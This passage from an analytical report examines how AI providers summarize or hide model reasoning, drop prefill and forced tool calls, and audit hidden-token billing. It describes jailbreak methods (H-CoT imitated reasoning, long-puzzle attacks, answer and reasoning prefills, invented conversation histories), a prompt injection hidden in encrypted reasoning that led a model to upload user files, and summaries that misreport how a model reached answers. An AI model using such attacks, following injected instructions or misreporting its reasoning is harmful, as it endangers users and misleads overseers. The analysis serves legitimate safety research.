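| DeepSeek-R1 | Full trace | 79.2% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Reasoning shown in the interface | 91.6% | 100.0% |

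*Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that now covers H-CoT, reports that refusals fell from 98% to below 2% "across models" including o1/o3, R1 and Gemini. The results do not support that. Kuo and colleagues say the rate fell below 2% only in some cases, and no model's average fell from 98% to below 2%. On o1, the share of attacks that failed dropped from 99.2% to 5.4%. R1 and Gemini did not start near 98%, since they gave harmful answers to most of the requests without any attack. The failed attacks also include evasive answers, which the averages don't separate from refusals, so outright refusals may have been rarer than these figures suggest.

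OpenAI's low starting figures also partly reflect how the test set was built. Kuo and colleagues used o1's refusals to check that their requests were harmful enough, so o1 was partly guaranteed to do well before the attack. A test set built around R1's refusals might have narrowed the gap between the two companies.

The three largest increases were all in OpenAI models, none of which showed its raw trace. The attackers saw only ChatGPT's summaries for o1 and o1-pro. They saw no reasoning from o3-mini, but imitations based on o1 still worked on it. H-CoT is weak evidence for replacing full traces with summaries, because OpenAI already did this for o1 when the attack succeeded. It is better evidence that one model's displayed reasoning can put a similar model at risk, even if the second model displays none.

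Kuo and colleagues recommended hiding any reasoning about safety. They welcomed a change to the web version of o3-mini, which had begun to show "None" in place of its reasoning on some dangerous requests. This would give attackers fewer clues about why the model refused. But the imitation reasoning used in the attacks mostly resembled ordinary work on a task, and OpenAI still showed summaries of that kind of reasoning. The researchers also acknowledged that attacks would still transfer between models. They proposed another defense that doesn't depend on secrecy, which is to separate any reasoning-like text from the user's actual request, judge the request alone, and discard the added text if the request is dangerous.

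Displayed reasoning was probably valuable to attackers in January 2025. Kuo and colleagues' best alternative attack on o1, which used a cipher and no displayed reasoning, succeeded 32.0% of the time. The same attack succeeded 75.4% of the time against o3-mini, but its answers were much less harmful, averaging 1.42 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 4.51 for H-CoT. Kuo and colleagues didn't report results for imitations written by someone who had never seen a model's reasoning, which would have given a much better estimate of how valuable seeing it was.

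### Attacks that need no view of the trace

By October 2025, attackers could do at least as well without seeing the model's reasoning. Zhao and colleagues turned their finding about long reasoning into a jailbreak that gives the model a long, harmless puzzle to work through before it reaches the harmful request. They used a second model to improve the prompts automatically, based on whether the target refused and how long it reasoned, but it did not need the text of the reasoning. Hiding that text would not have hidden its length, since providers that bill for reasoning tokens generally report how many the model used.

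On 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 99% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% against o4-mini, 100% against Grok 3 Mini and 94% against Claude 4 Sonnet. It succeeded every time against R1, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2 Thinking. o4-mini blocked only six more requests than R1, which suggests that keeping reasoning secret is not an important defense against this attack.

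Zhao and colleagues also ran H-CoT on the same requests. It succeeded 60% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65% against o4-mini and 66% against Grok 3 Mini, but only 11% against Claude 4 Sonnet. They ran these tests to show that their own attack was stronger, and automated judges scored the answers, so small differences mean little, but the gap between Claude and the other models is large. Claude's protection against H-CoT's imitated reasoning did almost nothing to stop the puzzle used in their own attack.

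The differences between R1's and OpenAI's models' results don't show that hiding reasoning makes a model safer. In the assessment by Zhou and colleagues, o3-mini began a simulated phishing attack in only 5% of trials, while the other models did so in over 95%. These results didn't depend on exploiting a displayed trace, since all the models received the same task and o3-mini was much more likely to decline it. In the H-CoT tests, undisguised requests succeeded against R1 79.2% of the time, and R1 would still have answered them if DeepSeek had hidden every trace. H-CoT raised the success rate by 17.6 percentage points, which is roughly the most that hiding R1's reasoning could have prevented in this test.

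OpenAI credited reasoning with making o1-preview respond more safely than GPT-4o on its set of jailbreaks, and a model can use its reasoning to recognize a trick. But Zhao and colleagues show that reasoning can also bury the request that the model should refuse. Asking for more reasoning is not a reliable defense. When they attacked GPT-5-mini on 50 requests, it complied with 36 at minimal effort, 38 at low and 34 at high, differences too small to show a trend. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) reports a similar result for gpt-oss, where two attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time at every effort level.

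Attackers can also use model reasoning to improve jailbreak prompts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which one model reasons about a prompt's flaws and another rewrites the prompt, repeatedly. A provider can't prevent this by hiding its own model's reasoning, because the attack relies on reasoning by the attacker's models.

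Showing a model's reasoning helps an attacker somewhat, because a trace can reveal which part of a request led to a refusal and provides text to imitate. With open parameters, an attacker can also edit the reasoning directly or remove the refusal signal, as Zhao and colleagues did in their experiment. Releasing parameters therefore gives an attacker much more than displaying a trace does. A company like Alibaba can keep its parameters closed and still let customers read the reasoning.

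Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers monitor the refusal signal inside the model as it reasons, and intervene if it fades. A provider could do this whether it shows users the full trace, a summary or nothing. The developer of an open-weight model could build in the same safeguard, but anyone who downloaded the model could switch it off.

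## Google and Anthropic replace raw reasoning with summaries

For a few months in early 2025, developers could also read the full reasoning of two leading closed models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In May 2025 both companies moved to summaries. Google replaced the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which developers were already using, while Anthropic kept showing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's full reasoning but summarized that of its next models, Claude 4.

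### Google removes raw thoughts from AI Studio

Google AI Studio is a website where developers try out Gemini models and refine their prompts. When Google stopped returning raw reasoning through the API, it kept showing it in AI Studio because developers found it useful. In May 2025, Google replaced the raw reasoning there with summaries too.

Developers on Google's forum called the change a "massive regression". VentureBeat reported that they had used the traces to find where the reasoning behind a wrong answer failed and to adjust their prompts and system instructions. Traces were especially useful for agents, which carry out a series of steps, and one developer said they had "helped enormously in tuning agentic workflows correctly". Another said that having to guess why the model had failed led to "incredibly frustrating, repetitive loops trying to fix things".

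In the forum thread *Massive Regression*, a product manager for the Gemini API promised early notice of future changes and asked developers to help Google get the summaries to the right level of detail. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, later wrote that the value of raw thoughts "is clear" and that bringing them back to AI Studio was "something we can explore". He said he could imagine them becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models do more during their reasoning.

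Neither of them explained why Google had removed the text from AI Studio. The first said only that product teams sometimes have to weigh many pros and cons. Kilpatrick defended using summaries in the Gemini app because very few people there read the thoughts, but he agreed that developers were different. He added that API users had gained something, since they had seen no reasoning at all for months.

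Kilpatrick called the summary "purely cosmetic" because it is made afterwards and the model still reasons with its full thoughts. That was a fair answer to developers who suspected that summaries had made Gemini's answers worse, but it didn't help those who needed the missing text for debugging. Google's API still returned the full reasoning only in encrypted form when Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) tested it in July 2026 for *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*.

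Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, doubted that developers had lost much. He told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of raw traces, and that DeepSeek-R1 had produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" on a simple planning problem. More fundamentally, he argued that a trace may not show how the model reached its answer. In several experiments, models trained on false traces with correct results learned to solve problems as well as models trained on carefully chosen traces.

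This is a good reason not to treat a trace as a full explanation, but debugging doesn't require one. If a trace shows that the model misread an instruction, the developer can reword the instruction and see whether the answer improves. Kambhampati compared a summary to a lesson from a teacher who solves a new problem with many false starts, then explains the solution in whatever order helps the students. The students understand the solution better but learn less about how the teacher found it.

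### Anthropic goes from full text to an empty field

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 with its reasoning visible. Since then, it has twice reduced how much of its models' reasoning customers can see.

| Claude models | What the API returns by default | The most a setting can return |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 Sonnet | Full trace | Full trace |
| Claude 4 to 4.6 | Summary, with more detail in its first few lines | The same summary |
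| Opus 4.7 and later models | Empty field | Summary |

In its guide for Claude 4, Anthropic said that summaries provided the full benefits of the model's thinking "while preventing misuse". It didn't specify the misuse, but it may have been worried about rivals training on the traces or about harmful material in them. An example from Panfilov and colleagues supports the second worry. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to think about why some cars are easy to steal, but to answer only with advice for manufacturers. The answer was harmless, but the trace they recovered described the cars' weaknesses.

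The more detailed opening lines were a concession to developers, and Anthropic called them particularly helpful for prompt engineering. They would help a developer check whether the model had understood the request, but not find a mistake halfway through a long trace. Anthropic dropped them in Claude Mythos Preview, where the summary starts from the first token.

The second step came with Opus 4.7. On 16 April 2026, Willison (2026) updated his Claude plug-in, in *llm-anthropic 0.25*, to support the model and added an option to display its thinking. Even with the option on, his tool showed the summaries only in JSON output and logs. If the provider returns an empty field by default, people who use a product built on the model see no reasoning unless its developer requests a summary and displays it.

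Developers can still turn on summaries for every current Claude model that reasons, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Even then, Anthropic sometimes withholds part of the reasoning for safety reasons and returns only an encrypted block. Asking the model to write out its reasoning in the reply doesn't reliably get around this, because newer models may refuse.

Anthropic is also testing progress notes, which the model writes between tool calls to tell the user what it has found and what it will do next. In Anthropic's example, an agent fixing a login problem reports that it has found the cause and is about to edit a file. A second model shortens each note before the user sees it. When a developer turns on full summaries, the notes arrive in the same kind of field as summaries of the reasoning, so a reader can't tell whether a sentence condenses the model's private reasoning or a note it wrote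 for the user.

### Full traces by arrangement

In the Claude 4 and 4.5 period, Anthropic invited customers who "in rare cases" needed the raw trace to contact its sales team. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, referred them to their account team. Anthropic's current guide no longer contains the offer. The company may have ended it, or may still provide raw traces under private contracts.

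Some outside evaluators do get raw traces. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got access to raw reasoning under agreed terms from companies that took part in its pilot risk assessment. Google DeepMind has said it may also grant access where this is proportionate to a specific goal of an assessment. These arrangements are for checking the models' safety, so they don't help a developer who wants to know why an application failed.

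### How a summary is made

A second model summarizes Claude's reasoning, and the model that answers never receives the summary. Customers can start receiving the summary before it is complete. Google also generates its summaries after the model has reasoned. Keeping the summary separate prevents a bad one from misleading the model later in the conversation. As with OpenAI's summaries, it also relieves the pressure to make the reasoning trace itself presentable.

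But summarization adds a second model that affects what readers see. According to AWS, the instructions given to the summarizer may change, and Anthropic has said that its summarization in general may change. Suppose a researcher collects Claude's summaries for six months and finds that they mention doubt less and less. Claude may have become more confident, or Anthropic may have told the summarizer to be brief. The researcher can't tell which, because neither the raw reasoning nor the summarizer's instructions are public.

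### What a summary keeps and what it loses

Panfilov and colleagues compared summaries with close approximations of the hidden traces, which they recovered through a flaw in how providers handled encrypted reasoning. The providers have since fixed the flaw. On a set of programming problems, Claude's traces were about five times as long as its summaries. Much of the omitted text may be repetition, so the ratio alone is a poor measure of a summary's quality.

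Their most striking example is a geometry problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. The task is to find the smallest possible total distance from a point to the five corners of a pentagon, given its side lengths and two of its angles. In the recovered trace, Claude Opus 4.8 begins by calling it a known AIME problem and giving the correct answer, 60. It then tries to recall the problem's source, names the wrong year, considers and rejects 387 as an answer, and decides to compute the result properly.

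In the summary, Claude starts with the law of cosines, finds two lengths, notices a pattern, identifies two right-angled triangles and then begins setting up coordinates. Nothing in it suggests that Claude began with an answer or was trying to remember one. A student reading it would reasonably think that Claude was working the problem out from scratch.

The difference matters because a derivation of 60 from the geometry is evidence that 60 is right. If the model instead remembered 60 and then looked for a way to reach it, the derivation may still be valid, but the model had a reason to favor steps that led there. The summary would mislead someone even more if they used it to judge whether Claude can solve unfamiliar problems, since remembering a published answer is a different ability.

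Panfilov and colleagues then looked at a small set of problems from the 2025 competition. They kept only recovered traces within 5% of the token count the API reported, which left 18 from Opus 4.8 and 15 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A language model flagged possible mismatches, and the researchers read every pair themselves.

Nine of the 18 Opus traces stated the answer before deriving it, and so did eight of the nine corresponding summaries. Panfilov and colleagues attribute the difference in the remaining case to one phrase. The trace has "Let me verify by computing" where the summary has "Let me set up coordinates", which makes a check of a known answer look like an independent solution. But the summary they print for this problem also opens with the answer, 293, so a careful reader would still learn that the answer came first, and the failure is quite mild. They don't say whether the pentagon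 problem is one of the 18.

Two other examples show different kinds of loss:

- In a problem about the area of a triangle, Opus half-remembered a value for the area, marked it with a question mark and then abandoned it for a calculation. The summary reports the abandoned value as a fact and gives the calculated one shortly afterwards. The reader gets two incompatible areas and no hint that the first was a guess.
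- In a probability problem, GPT-5.6 Sol counted 1,920 favorable arrangements out of 10,395 and simplified the fraction. The trace ended with some remarks about how to format the reply. OpenAI's summary covers only those remarks and contains no mathematics at all.

These examples don't show how often summaries fail. Panfilov and colleagues write in their main text of a "considerable number" of unfaithful summaries, but their count for Opus is more favorable, with eight of nine early answers surviving. The sample is small, has one attempt per problem and covers only competition mathematics, where a model may well have seen the answers in training. The recovered traces are also transcriptions by another model. A matching length is good evidence that little is missing, but it can't guarantee the wording, which matters for the 293 example because it depends on a single phrase.

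Panfilov and colleagues think the errors are to be expected when a weaker model summarizes a stronger one's work. The errors don't look like an attempt to deceive. A summarizer told to produce a clear account will tend to drop hesitation and false starts, which are often what someone checking the reasoning most needs to see.

A fluent summary can also hide how hard the raw trace is to read. The GPT traces that Panfilov and colleagues recovered often consisted of clipped, repetitive fragments, such as "We need need comply". Davies and Bearman want companies to rate the readability of raw traces on a scale from 0 to 4, so outsiders can track any decline. Customers can't judge readability from summaries, because the summarizer would turn even a trace that scored 1 into ordinary English.

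### Why nobody outside can measure the failure rate

No larger controlled measurement of the faithfulness of these summaries seems to have been published. A provider could run one fairly cheaply by planting a hint in a few thousand prompts, finding the traces where the model mentions relying on it, and counting how many of the matching summaries include that mention. It could do the same with guesses, rejected approaches and plans to cheat.

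Outsiders can plant the hint, see that it changed the answer and check the summary. But if the summary doesn't mention the hint, they can't tell whether the model left it out of the trace or the summarizer dropped it. Researchers could summarize the traces of an open-weight model instead, but they would be testing their own summarizer, not Anthropic's or Google's.

Nobody has published a figure for how accurately these summaries reflect the original reasoning, though a summary is the only account of it that most paying users will ever get. The five indicators that Davies and Bearman ask companies to publish would not provide one. They include whether the trace reflects the model's actual computation and whether a monitor reading it catches harmful behavior, but none covers whether the customer's summary matches the trace. That omission is understandable in a proposal about safety monitoring,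 since a provider's own monitors can read the original trace.

### Assumptions and instructions the user never sees

The area problem has an everyday equivalent. Suppose a company asks a model when a contract expires, and its start date is written as 03/04/2026. The model might write in its reasoning that it is assuming this means 3 April. If the summary gives the start date as 3 April without mentioning the assumption, the user has no reason to check it, although an American company would probably have meant 4 March. The full trace would have shown the assumption.

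A more serious worry is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page and the model follows them as if they came from the user. A Hacker News commenter discussing 0o_MrPatrick_o0's *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output* refused to use models with hidden reasoning, arguing that an attacker could plant a secret objective in the reasoning and keep it out of the summary and the answer.

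That is one user's fear, not a documented attack on a summarizer. Panfilov and colleagues showed something close to it by planting an instruction in an encrypted block of reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote a script that did what the user asked but also uploaded the user's presentation to an outside server. Anyone who read the code could see the upload, though the instruction appeared nowhere in the readable conversation.

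Even when the reasoning is hidden, a user's own program receives every tool call if it runs the model's tools, and it can log or block each one. But the calls don't explain why the model made them. An agent that opens an unexpected file may have a good reason, and the raw reasoning might show whether the idea came from the task or from a sentence in somebody's email. The model that writes the summary may leave that sentence out.

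### Bills for tokens the customer cannot count

Customers often have to pay for reasoning they can't read. Thinking is always on for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Developers can request less effort, which the model treats as guidance, or set a strict limit on total output, but neither option lets them check whether the bill is correct.

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. It cites a test of OpenAI's o3 that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) uses the term "token inflation" for increasing the hidden token count to raise the bill without necessarily improving the answer. A provider could report a false number, or it could add filler that costs little to generate to the reasoning and count that.

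CoIn is a proposed audit that would let an independent auditor check the count without reading the trace:

1. The provider divides the trace into blocks. Using a model chosen by the auditor, it turns each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It computes a hash of each token's embeddings. A hash is a short code that changes if the input changes. The provider combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one code is left, and gives that code to the auditor. It is now committed to a particular set of tokens.
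3. The customer picks some tokens at random. The provider reveals their embeddings and the other hashes needed to recompute the final code. If the result doesn't match, the provider has changed something.
4. Small neural networks score whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer. This step is meant to catch filler.

In tests, CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts while revealing less than 4% of the tokens. When a provider forged just 10% of the tokens, however, the audit caught it only 40.1% of the time. The audit also works only if the provider agrees to build the whole structure.

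*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) proposes PALACE, a method that requires less from the provider during each request. A trained model estimates from the prompt and answer how much reasoning should have been needed, and flags bills that are far from the estimate. The same answer can follow from a short trace or a long one, so the audit has to tolerate a wide range, which weakens it.

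In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a dishonest provider could overcharge without being caught by either method or by a third method, a statistical audit.

| Audit | What the auditor relies on | Average inflation that escaped detection |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Embeddings of the hidden trace | 1,469% |
| PALACE | An estimate based on the prompt and answer | 247% |
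| Statistical audit | Reported counts, with the full trace visible | 50.85% |

By repeating the genuine trace several times, a provider could inflate the token count by 1,469%, turning an honest $100 bill into one for $1,569. Every copy passed because it was relevant to the answer. Rejecting exact duplicates helped, but a provider that added a few stray tokens to each copy could still inflate the count by 687%. CoIn's hashes prove that the provider chose the text before the audit began, but not that the model wrote it while answering the question.

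With PALACE, a provider could raise the estimate by about 30% on average by rewriting its answers in a longer style. The 247% figure requires more control, because the provider also supplied misleading data for training the auditor's model.

The last row of the table shows that publishing the trace instead of a summary would not let users fully verify their bill. The same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. A word such as "unhappy" might be one token or two, and a reader who sees only the letters can't tell which the model generated. Still, the possible overcharge is far smaller with a readable trace, at 50.85% rather than 1,469%.

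Hoque and colleagues show that a dishonest company could overcharge without being caught, but none of this is evidence that any provider does. They propose checks based on evidence the company doesn't control. Secure hardware could certify what the model ran, a cryptographic proof could accompany each answer, or a third party could run the request again.

The best evidence about real bills comes from Panfilov and colleagues, who recovered reasoning traces for 120 programming problems. They fed the text back to the model that had produced it and compared the new token count with the one on the original bill. The two were close for most problems. The researchers assumed that the bills were exact and used them to check their transcriptions, but the same comparison can be used to check the bills. If Anthropic had billed for five times the reasoning that Claude produced, the recovered text should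 have had far fewer tokens than the bill listed.

The check is weaker for OpenAI and Google, because the researchers made many attempts and favored the transcriptions whose length best matched the bill. All the counts came from the providers' own software. Even so, the check is weak evidence against large overcharges, particularly at Anthropic. Customers can't repeat it, because the providers have closed the flaw it relied on.

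## Anthropic stops letting users start Claude's reply

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's customers could read only summaries of Claude's reasoning, but they could still write the beginning of its answer. Anthropic removed that ability in February, starting with Claude Opus 4.6. The API returns an error if a request to a Claude 4.6 or later model ends with a partial reply for Claude to continue.

### What developers used prefill for

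An example in Anthropic's old guide shows how much a developer could control with a few words. The user asks for Claude's favorite color, and the developer starts the reply by saying that Claude has no favorite but that "if I had to pick, it would be green because". Claude then has to give a reason for liking green, even though it didn't choose the color.

Most uses were more mundane. A program that expects JSON can fail if the reply opens with a friendly sentence, and prefilling the opening bracket prevented that. For role-play, Anthropic suggested starting the reply with the character's name in square brackets to help Claude stay in character through long conversations. Developers could also send back a reply that had been cut off and have Claude continue from the last word.

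Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends a replacement for each of these uses.

| Earlier use of prefill | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|
| Fixing a format such as JSON | Structured outputs, a feature that makes the reply follow a given schema |
| Sorting text into categories | Structured outputs, or a tool that accepts only the valid labels |
| Skipping the preamble | An instruction in the system prompt, with any stray preamble deleted afterwards |
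| Getting past an unnecessary refusal | A clear request in the user's message |
| Continuing an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes the end of the interrupted text |
| Repeating reminders in a long conversation | The same reminders in the user's turn |

Structured outputs are arguably better than prefill for JSON, because they constrain the whole reply, while prefill fixed only its beginning. Most of the other replacements are instructions that Claude usually follows but might not, whereas a prefilled sentence was guaranteed to start the reply.

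The change also caused some disruption. A developer writing as ProAndMax complained in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* that there had been "no deprecation period" and published a tool that turns each prefill into an instruction to begin the reply with those words. In *Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that sessions with Claude 4.6 models ran normally for several turns and then crashed with the prefill error. The user suspected that Antigravity was accidentally putting one of Claude's messages last in the request, which the API treats as a prefill.

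### Anthropic's two explanations

In its developer guide, Anthropic says that its models are now intelligent enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most tasks that used prefill no longer need it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, gives a different explanation, calling prefill "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models".

Both explanations can be true. Better models made prefill easier to remove, but that alone is a weak reason to break working programs, so Anthropic's main motive was probably to prevent misuse. One legitimate use of prefill was to get past refusals that developers considered unnecessary, and the same technique works on refusals that Anthropic wants Claude to keep.

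Anthropic gave no figures for this misuse, but researchers had already published attacks. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) cites two of them. Andriushchenko and colleagues jailbroke the entire Claude family by combining prefill with a random search for effective text. Li and colleagues reported success rates above 99% on several leading models, including closed ones that accepted prefill.

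Prefilling a reply also skips the reasoning, and in 2025 Anthropic already didn't allow prefill with extended thinking, its name for Claude's reasoning mode. But that can't fully explain the new rule, because the API rejects prefills for Opus 4.6 even when developers turn its reasoning off.

### Forced tool use

Anthropic later removed another way to control how Claude's response begins. Claude normally decides whether to call a tool, but developers could require it to call one, or to call a specific one. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, reject requests that force a tool call. So do Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

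A developer who wants these models to call a tool has to explain in the prompt when the tool applies and leave the decision to Claude. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers can still use "strict tool use" to make any call's inputs match a schema.

Anthropic announced the change without giving a reason. It may want the models to reason before they act, since a forced response starts with the tool call and contains no reasoning. Anthropic has some evidence that reasoning makes models safer, because its automated audit of Opus 4.6 found that the model was more likely to comply with harmful requests when its reasoning was off. But this doesn't fully explain the change, because Claude Fable 5's reasoning also can't be turned off, and Anthropic still lets developers force it to use tools.

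### Why the opening words matter so much

A language model generates a reply one token at a time. The probability of each token depends on the request and on all the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole reply is a product:

P(reply | request) = P(y₁ | request) × P(y₂ | request, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | request, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If the user supplies the first *k* tokens of the reply, the model no longer has to choose them, so the product no longer includes their probabilities. The model starts at token *k* + 1 as if it had written the first *k* itself.

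Suppose a bookshop trains its assistant not to give away the endings of detective novels, and a customer asks who committed the murder. The assistant could spoil the book by replying "The culprit is Ada". For simplicity, we'll treat each word as one token and ignore other ways of naming her.

| Next word | Probability, given the request and the words before it |
|---|---|
| The | 0.02 |
| culprit | 0.90 |
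| is | 0.98 |
| Ada | 0.95 |

The probability of this reply is 0.02 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 1.7%. In 98% of cases, the assistant instead starts with a word such as "Sorry" and refuses. If the customer can prefill "The culprit is", only the last factor remains, so the probability that the assistant names Ada is 95%.

The bookshop's training made "The" an unlikely first word but hardly affected which word came after "The culprit is". In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which first appeared in 2024, Qi and colleagues argued that safety training likewise mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) explain prefill similarly in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. Models often learn to make a refusal likely immediately after a harmful request, and a prefill moves them past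 that point.

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis add that the model then keeps going because it learned to continue text coherently before its safety training. After a model agrees to help, the most coherent continuation is usually the help itself.

A developer can try to fix this by training the model to recover from a bad start. The bookshop could add training examples in which the reply begins with "The culprit is" and ends with "better left for you to discover". If that cut the probability of "Ada" coming next from 95% to 20%, the prefill would still succeed 20% of the time. Without a prefill, the probability of the spoiler would fall from 1.7% to about 0.35%.

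Dotsinski and Eustratiadis report that this kind of training, by Qi and colleagues and others, has made models much more robust to prefill. Other defenses train on the model's internal activations instead of its text. As far as Dotsinski and Eustratiadis knew, no one had tested any of these defenses against their own stronger attack, which uses an optimizer to find the text that starts the reply.

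### How well prefill works on open-weight models

Researchers have mostly studied prefill on open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can prefill it. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tried three simple prefills on three fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B. They counted an attack as successful if any of the three prefills got the model to comply. When asked directly, each model refused more than 93% of the harmful requests.

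On 520 requests, the combined prefills succeeded 87.7% of the time against Llama and 26.9% against Gemma. On the first 100 of those requests, they succeeded 90% of the time against Llama, 22% against Gemma and 99% against Qwen. Qwen seemed the least likely of the three to comply when asked directly, so a model's refusal rate on plain requests is a poor predictor of how it will handle a prefill.

Gemma often began writing the kind of text the attacker wanted, then broke off and refused, sometimes in the middle of an awkward transition. The bookshop's assistant would behave the same way after learning to recover. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis don't claim that this behavior fully explains the difference, and they don't show that Google trained Gemma to do it.

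On Qwen, a small change to the punctuation and layout of the standard prefill raised its success rate from 61% to 98%. A developer who tested a defense only against the standard wording could easily conclude that the model was much safer than it was. Running and judging all the prefill tests took about seven hours on a single high-end graphics processor. By comparison, preparation alone took about 64 hours for an older attack that searches for effective text to add to the user's message, and that attack did little better than asking directly on Llama and Gemma.

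Struppek and colleagues, at the research institute FAR.AI, ran a much larger study. They tested 50 models with 23 kinds of prefill, using 179 requests that mostly concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request, they wrote 115 prefills, five of each kind. They also sent each request 115 times without a prefill, which matters because a model that usually refuses may still comply if asked often enough. An answer counted only if two judge models both rated it as substantial help.

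Without prefill, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. Kimi K2 Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused most often. With prefill, the differences between models mostly disappeared:

- The best single kind of prefill succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, gpt-oss-120b and the version of Qwen3-Next without reasoning.
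- When the researchers counted success with any of the 115 prefills, nearly every model came close to 100%. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next did best, at 75%.
- Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

The near-100% figures are for a persistent attacker with many prefills to try. A single careless attempt was much less reliable. Even with five attempts per request, a generic statement of agreement succeeded on an average of 19.6% of requests across six recent models, one that mentioned the topic on 47.1%, and the best kind of prefill on 73.7%.

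A jailbreak is less worrying if it also makes the model less capable, so Struppek and colleagues measured how prefill affected scores on ordinary mathematics problems. gpt-oss-120b normally solved 96.2% of them. When the researchers prefilled its answer and left its reasoning empty, its score fell by 10 to 54 percentage points with almost all kinds of prefill. The Qwen3-Next models' scores fell little or not at all with most kinds.

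That drop is only mildly reassuring, because many harmful requests require facts rather than difficult reasoning. Struppek and colleagues didn't test highly technical requests, where the drop would probably matter more. They also relied on automated judges and didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct.

These results can't be used to estimate how vulnerable Claude was, because Anthropic can run separate filters on its models' inputs and outputs. Removing prefill also protects a closed model more than an open-weight one, because an attacker can edit an open-weight model's parameters to remove its refusals. Struppek and colleagues tested copies of gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next altered in this way, and the copies complied about as often as the originals did under the full set of prefills. Attackers can't edit Claude's parameters, so they couldn't easily replace prefill once Anthropic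 removed it.

### Prefilling the reasoning

Struppek and colleagues also placed prefills at the start of the reasoning trace. With DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7 and the Qwen3 models, successful attacks usually produced harmful material inside the trace, often as well-organized instructions. Many of these models then refused in the final answer. The researchers still counted these attacks as successful because whoever runs the model can read the trace.

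The attacker therefore needs to read the reasoning as well as write it. If a provider accepted reasoning prefills but returned only the final answer, an attacker would often see just the refusal. Also returning a summary of the reasoning would be riskier, because it might repeat some of the harmful material.

gpt-oss-120b resisted prefills in its reasoning quite well. Even with every kind of prefill available, the attackers succeeded on only 25% of requests, because the model usually explained briefly that the request was disallowed and then refused. When they left the reasoning empty and prefilled the answer, they succeeded on at least 99%. The model's reasoning was evidently protecting it, and prefilling the answer let attackers skip that protection.

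The researchers then wrote a reasoning prefill that imitated how gpt-oss normally begins to think about a request. It succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered the model's score on the mathematics problems by only 4.8 percentage points. The harmful answers averaged 2,912 tokens, compared with 1,754 for the general-purpose prefills. A similar prefill for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next succeeded on 54.8% of requests, 22.4 percentage points more than the best general-purpose prefill.

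Reasoning can protect a model when it is the model's own, but much less when an attacker has written a convincing beginning. H-CoT exploits the same weakness by putting imitation reasoning in the user's message, so blocking prefill doesn't stop it.

### Invented conversations

Claude 4.6 and later models still accept invented assistant messages earlier in a conversation. An attacker can give Claude a history in which it has already helped with several harmful requests, then add a new one. Anthropic calls this a full-turn prefill attack and describes it as less powerful than writing the start of the current reply.

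In the bookshop example, a customer could invent a conversation in which the assistant had already given away the endings of three other novels. That might make the assistant more likely, perhaps much more likely, to start its reply with "The". But it would still generate the first word itself, so it could still start with "Sorry".

Anthropic says that Opus 4.6 is still vulnerable to these attacks, though less so than other models, and that it does slightly better than Opus 4.5. Banning invented messages would be much harder than banning prefill, because developers have to send the conversation history themselves. The newest models check returned reasoning blocks, but this doesn't prevent the attack because an invented conversation doesn't have to include those blocks.

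### What researchers lose

Anthropic kept prefill for its own safety tests. For each model Anthropic assesses, an AI auditor runs about 2,400 investigations, in which it can invent users, tools and earlier messages. The auditor can still prefill Opus 4.6's replies, because this provides "some modest additional value" in getting the model to describe itself. Anthropic tells the model that scores the results not to count behavior caused by these prefills as a misuse risk, because customers can't prefill Opus 4.6's replies.

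Outside researchers who use the public API have lost this method, and their most important use for it is probably testing whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. Reading a trace can't settle that question, but researchers can learn more by changing the reasoning and watching what happens:

1. Ask a model for 17 × 24 and let it reason. It writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68.
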